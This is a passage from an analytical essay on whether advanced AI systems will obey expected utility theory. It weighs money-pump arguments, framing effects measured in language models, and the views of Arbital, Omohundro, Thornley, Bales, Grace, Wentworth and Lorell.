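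*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that common methods of training on human feedback generate rewards and do nothing to enforce coherence. It proposes penalties for breaking the axioms. If training drove the right penalties all the way to zero, then some probability distribution, some utility function or both would be certain to fit the model's behaviour. A penalty for framing alone could be as simple as

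(share choosing the sure option under gain wording − share choosing it under loss wording)².

For Llama 4 Maverick, whose shares in Chandramouli and Gernand's study were 84% and 5%, this penalty is about 0.62. A model that ignored the wording would score zero. Such a penalty is useful because it needs no correct answer, so it works even on the disease problem. But it reaches zero only on the pairs that someone has written, and a model could also score zero by always choosing the sure option, however good the gamble. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* similarly notes that consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

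The Arbital article lists several loopholes in its own argument, and two of them match these difficulties. One is pressure that fails to remove a particular form of incoherence. The other is a predictable class of inconsistencies so harmless to the agent that removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. The article adds that such an inconsistency is harmless only if it can't be exploited. Huang's near-tied moral dilemmas come close to meeting this condition. A framing effect in choosing between two ways of storing files meets it only if the agent values the two almost equally.

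Another loophole applies if developers get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with a great deal of computing power, and then prevent it from improving itself or creating other agents. Current language models partly fit this description, since developers train them with a fixed procedure at enormous expense and their weights stay the same while people use them. Arbital's practical advice is more cautious than its headline claim. It recommends that no safe development method should rely on an advanced agent being coherent, unless there are further safeguards.

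Even if an inconsistency causes an agent losses, the agent may not modify itself to remove it. Omohundro (2008) compares self-improvement to water finding its way downhill and then assumes, for the rest of the argument, that systems will attempt it. According to AI Impacts, an inconsistent agent would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, faced a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, treated that loss as a reason to become coherent, and could alter its own preferences. A language model in ordinary use cannot alter its preferences, and it often cannot detect an inconsistency because it is given only one wording of a problem. Its developers can make the change, but they will mainly want its preferences to match theirs, and it is less clear that they have a separate motive to make it coherent. AI Impacts concludes only that there is "non-zero pressure"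 towards coherence.

Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, has argued that the third condition is not trivial, even though nobody likes losing money. Take an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then trade the apple for $1. It considers each trade fair, so $1 must be as good to it as $2. More trades of this kind make any quantity of apples or dollars as good as any other. An agent that is implicitly indifferent between everything can call becoming coherent an improvement, but it could equally well call becoming less coherent an improvement.

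Grace offers this as a puzzle and doesn't claim that real agents are stuck in it. Slightly inconsistent people don't seem indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that they become more coherent over time. The Arbital article avoids the problem by assuming that the taxi rider has a coherent preference for money alongside its circular preference for cities. That seems reasonable when an inconsistency affects only a small part of what an agent wants, but it means that an agent must already be mostly coherent before its losses can count as a reason to become more coherent.

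Premise 4 also assumes that corrections take little effort. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He points out that being immune to a money pump has no benefit if nobody will operate it. To operate one, a trader needs to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. A perfectly coherent agent can still lose money to a fraudster with false information or an investor who knows more about the stock market. Developers might therefore do better to put their effort into teaching the agent about finance.

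Bales also describes a drawback for a system that designs its own successor. Suppose the taxi rider, which prefers Berkeley to San Jose, makes its successor's preferences consistent by reversing that one. The successor will then pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Jose, which the original rider considers a worse place to be. The correction may still be worthwhile, because the original's circular trips cost $150 a lap for as long as they go on, and a single unwelcome trip may be the lesser fault.

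*AI prediction case study 5* adds that an agent might reasonably fear becoming a maximizer. Expected utility maximizers sacrifice anything their utility function leaves out, so an agent that wrote its goals down badly could permanently lose something it valued. People lose a little money to extended warranties and marketing gimmicks without being ruined, and an agent that isn't yet a maximizer need not share a maximizer's intolerance of such small, avoidable losses. Bales thinks the downsides of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He allows that advanced systems may still move towards coherence, mostly in situations they are likely to meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

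### Whether the leftovers would be visible

Premise 5 also appears in Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written for Arbital in 2017. He expects that if a powerful machine goes in circles because avoiding them takes too much computation, human brains won't be able to see the circles either.

The reply assumes that seeing an error takes about as much computation as avoiding it. Sometimes it does, as when a club chess player tries to spot a grandmaster's mistakes. But with framing effects, the observer has an advantage unrelated to computing power, because the observer can compare two conversations while the model is in only one of them. Even the club player would notice if the grandmaster judged a position won on Monday and its mirror image lost on Tuesday.

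A defender could correctly answer that developers can make the same comparison and train the effect away. But the absence of visible errors then depends on someone having checked, so it doesn't follow from the system's intelligence.

### Free of human limits, but coherent?

Even if premise 1 is true and a system has none of the limits that make people inconsistent, we would still need premise 2 and a good deal more to show that the system is coherent.

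Proponents argue carefully for premise 2. Yudkowsky's essay describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, and a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, the hospital could have saved two more people and had $900,000 left over by buying the machine instead. If the administrator saves as many lives as the money allows, a single price per life will fit all the choices, though complications can arise when an option is too expensive for the remaining budget. When the choices are inconsistent, fewer people are saved, even though nobody in the example is trying to cheat the hospital.

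The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that examples like this are not enough to establish expected utility theory. The well-known theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't imply that an agent which breaks the axioms will lose anything. Showing that takes separate arguments, and the one for the completeness axiom is the weakest.

In his example of incomplete preferences, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Suppose it still has no preference once the dollar is added. Then no utility function can represent its preferences, because the egg alone and the egg with the dollar would both need the same utility as the album, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

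A trader could try to exploit this. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar and trades them for the album, since it has no preference against doing so. It then trades the album for the plain egg for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. But the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Because it gave up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the plain egg and keeps the album. Thornley shows that, if the agent can look ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against a preference.

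Thornley finds the error in an early source of the argument, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He says the derivation there overlooks both completeness and continuity.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences would have a reason to complete them. In their example, the two of them share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping.

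| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so they can easily get stuck with mushroom. To avoid this, they agree in advance that John will allow the first swap and David the second. After both swaps they have pepperoni, and each has gained one unit of utility. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can apply the agreement only with certain probabilities, chosen so that they end up with anchovy no more often than before. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system like this will tend to turn itself into a utility maximizer, and that a designer or a training process could also turn it into one from outside.

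In a comment on the post, Thornley answered that it covered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent could instead trade mushroom for anchovy, because it has no overall preference between them, and then trade anchovy for pepperoni. It would reach the better pizza with its preferences still incomplete. His answer seems right, but it shows only that agents don't have to complete their preferences to avoid such losses, not what training will produce.

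This dispute matters less for decision anomalies than for the general theory. The taxi rider has no gaps in its preferences among the three cities and still loses $150. A model that picks the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other can have a firm preference each time. With the kind of preference gap Thornley describes, a system without human limits could depart from expected utility theory, but that departure would have little to do with framing or the Allais paradox.

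Bales raises a different problem, that the conclusion may be empty. If utilities can depend on the time, the taxi rider is coherent after all, because it wanted to be in San Francisco at noon, San Jose at one and Berkeley at two, and it paid $50 for each. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function of this kind, so we learn nothing from knowing that an AI system maximizes one unless we also know something about what it wants.

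*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, also by Wentworth and Lorell, answers this by assigning utility only to final states. In its model, an agent moves between states step by step. Suppose the agent always stays where it is, although it could move to any other state. Staying is the best choice from a given state only if no other final state is better, so it is the best choice from every state only if all final states are equally good. If the agent prefers some final states to others, its policy is a mistake. The policy is an extreme form of status quo bias, and no trader or adversary is needed for it to harm the agent.

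The same reasoning covers framing. Suppose that in one state the agent is reading a report about the files that will survive a crash, and in another it is reading an equivalent report about the files that will be lost. It can reach the cautious design or the riskier one from either state. If its choice depends on the wording, then either it values the two designs equally or it sometimes picks the worse one. Wentworth and Lorell add that an agent whose results are within a small amount of the best possible can be inconsistent only between outcomes that differ in value by no more than about that amount. Strong optimization for a distant goal should therefore limit framing effects to choices between options of nearly equal value, though it need not remove them.

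The theorem does not include uncertainty, so it doesn't cover Allais's problem, and according to the paper that presents it, uncertainty about the current state would completely destroy the proof. The theorem also concerns distant goals, so it implies little about an agent that cares mostly about each step as it comes, such as giving an answer the user likes. One commenter objected that people move too easily from the modest claim that a utility function can represent an agent to the alarming claim that the agent will internally resemble a utility maximizer, a step the commenter called "un-argued for".

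Some writers assume coherence only to keep a model simple, so they don't need the human-limits reply. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that economists usually assume agents who make no mental mistakes, and that to a first approximation they can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. *AI prediction case study 5* suggests reading Omohundro similarly, as describing a simplified agent from which real designs will differ in ways that designers can then explain. Such a model can be useful even if its agents are more consistent than any real system, but it isn't evidence that real systems will be consistent.

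### The same test for the sceptics

Sceptics who cite human irrationality against coherent AI themselves assume, often without arguing for it, that whatever makes people inconsistent will be present in machines too. *AI prediction case study 5* treats people as possible counterexamples because others have argued that an AI could have any motivation a human has. This possibility doesn't make it likely that AI systems will be like us in this respect.

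The reply's examples are also weak, because none of the people in them need have violated an axiom of expected utility theory. The examples include a Puritan who thought learning made people fitter to serve Satan, people who sacrifice their mental abilities for other pleasures, and people who reject high-powered careers. One reader objected that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, which an expected utility maximizer would do if the pleasure was worth it. Allais's subjects would have been better examples, because their choices did violate an axiom.

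Bales offers two analogies, which he says are far from decisive. The first is that company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which exposes them to Condorcet's paradox. This is reasonable evidence that strong pressure can leave an exploitable inconsistency in place. It applies best to a network that reproduces the opinions of a crowd, and less well to one that developers have trained towards a single objective. The second is that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, which might mean that intelligence brings inconsistency. But the capuchins preferred a possible bonus to a possible deduction, which suggests that the animals' record is mixed.

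Thornley's argument has a similar limit. He shows that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences without being worse off for it, and one commenter asked him to describe a concrete case in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has them. The inheritance argument does better than most because pretraining is a way for AI systems to pick up human anomalies. But that doesn't establish that any particular anomaly will survive later training, as GPT-4o's very weak unprompted loss aversion suggests.

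Each side therefore owes something different for each proposed cause.

| Cause | What a defender of the reply owes | What a sceptic owes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited working memory | That the shortage produces the anomaly in people, and that capable systems don't have an equivalent shortage | That a network's shortage produces the same anomaly, and not just more mistakes |
| Evolved heuristics | That the heuristic solves a problem machines don't face, and that human text doesn't pass it on | That networks rediscover it without human choices to copy, or that a copied version survives later training |
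| Emotion | That the emotion produces the anomaly in people, and that nothing in a network does the same work | That an emotion-like state causes the anomaly in ordinary use, when nobody is steering the model |
| Sensitivity to wording | That capable systems put unfamiliar problems into a standard form without being told to | That the effect remains when both versions state every consequence and the wording carries no information |

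The reply's conclusion is that human anomalies give us no reason to expect predictable incoherence in advanced AI, so its defenders have to address every cause that matters. A sceptic can refute it by showing that a single cause carries over and keeps producing its anomaly as systems improve. But a sceptic who predicts that advanced AI will be about as inconsistent as people are, and in the same ways, has to argue for each anomaly separately.
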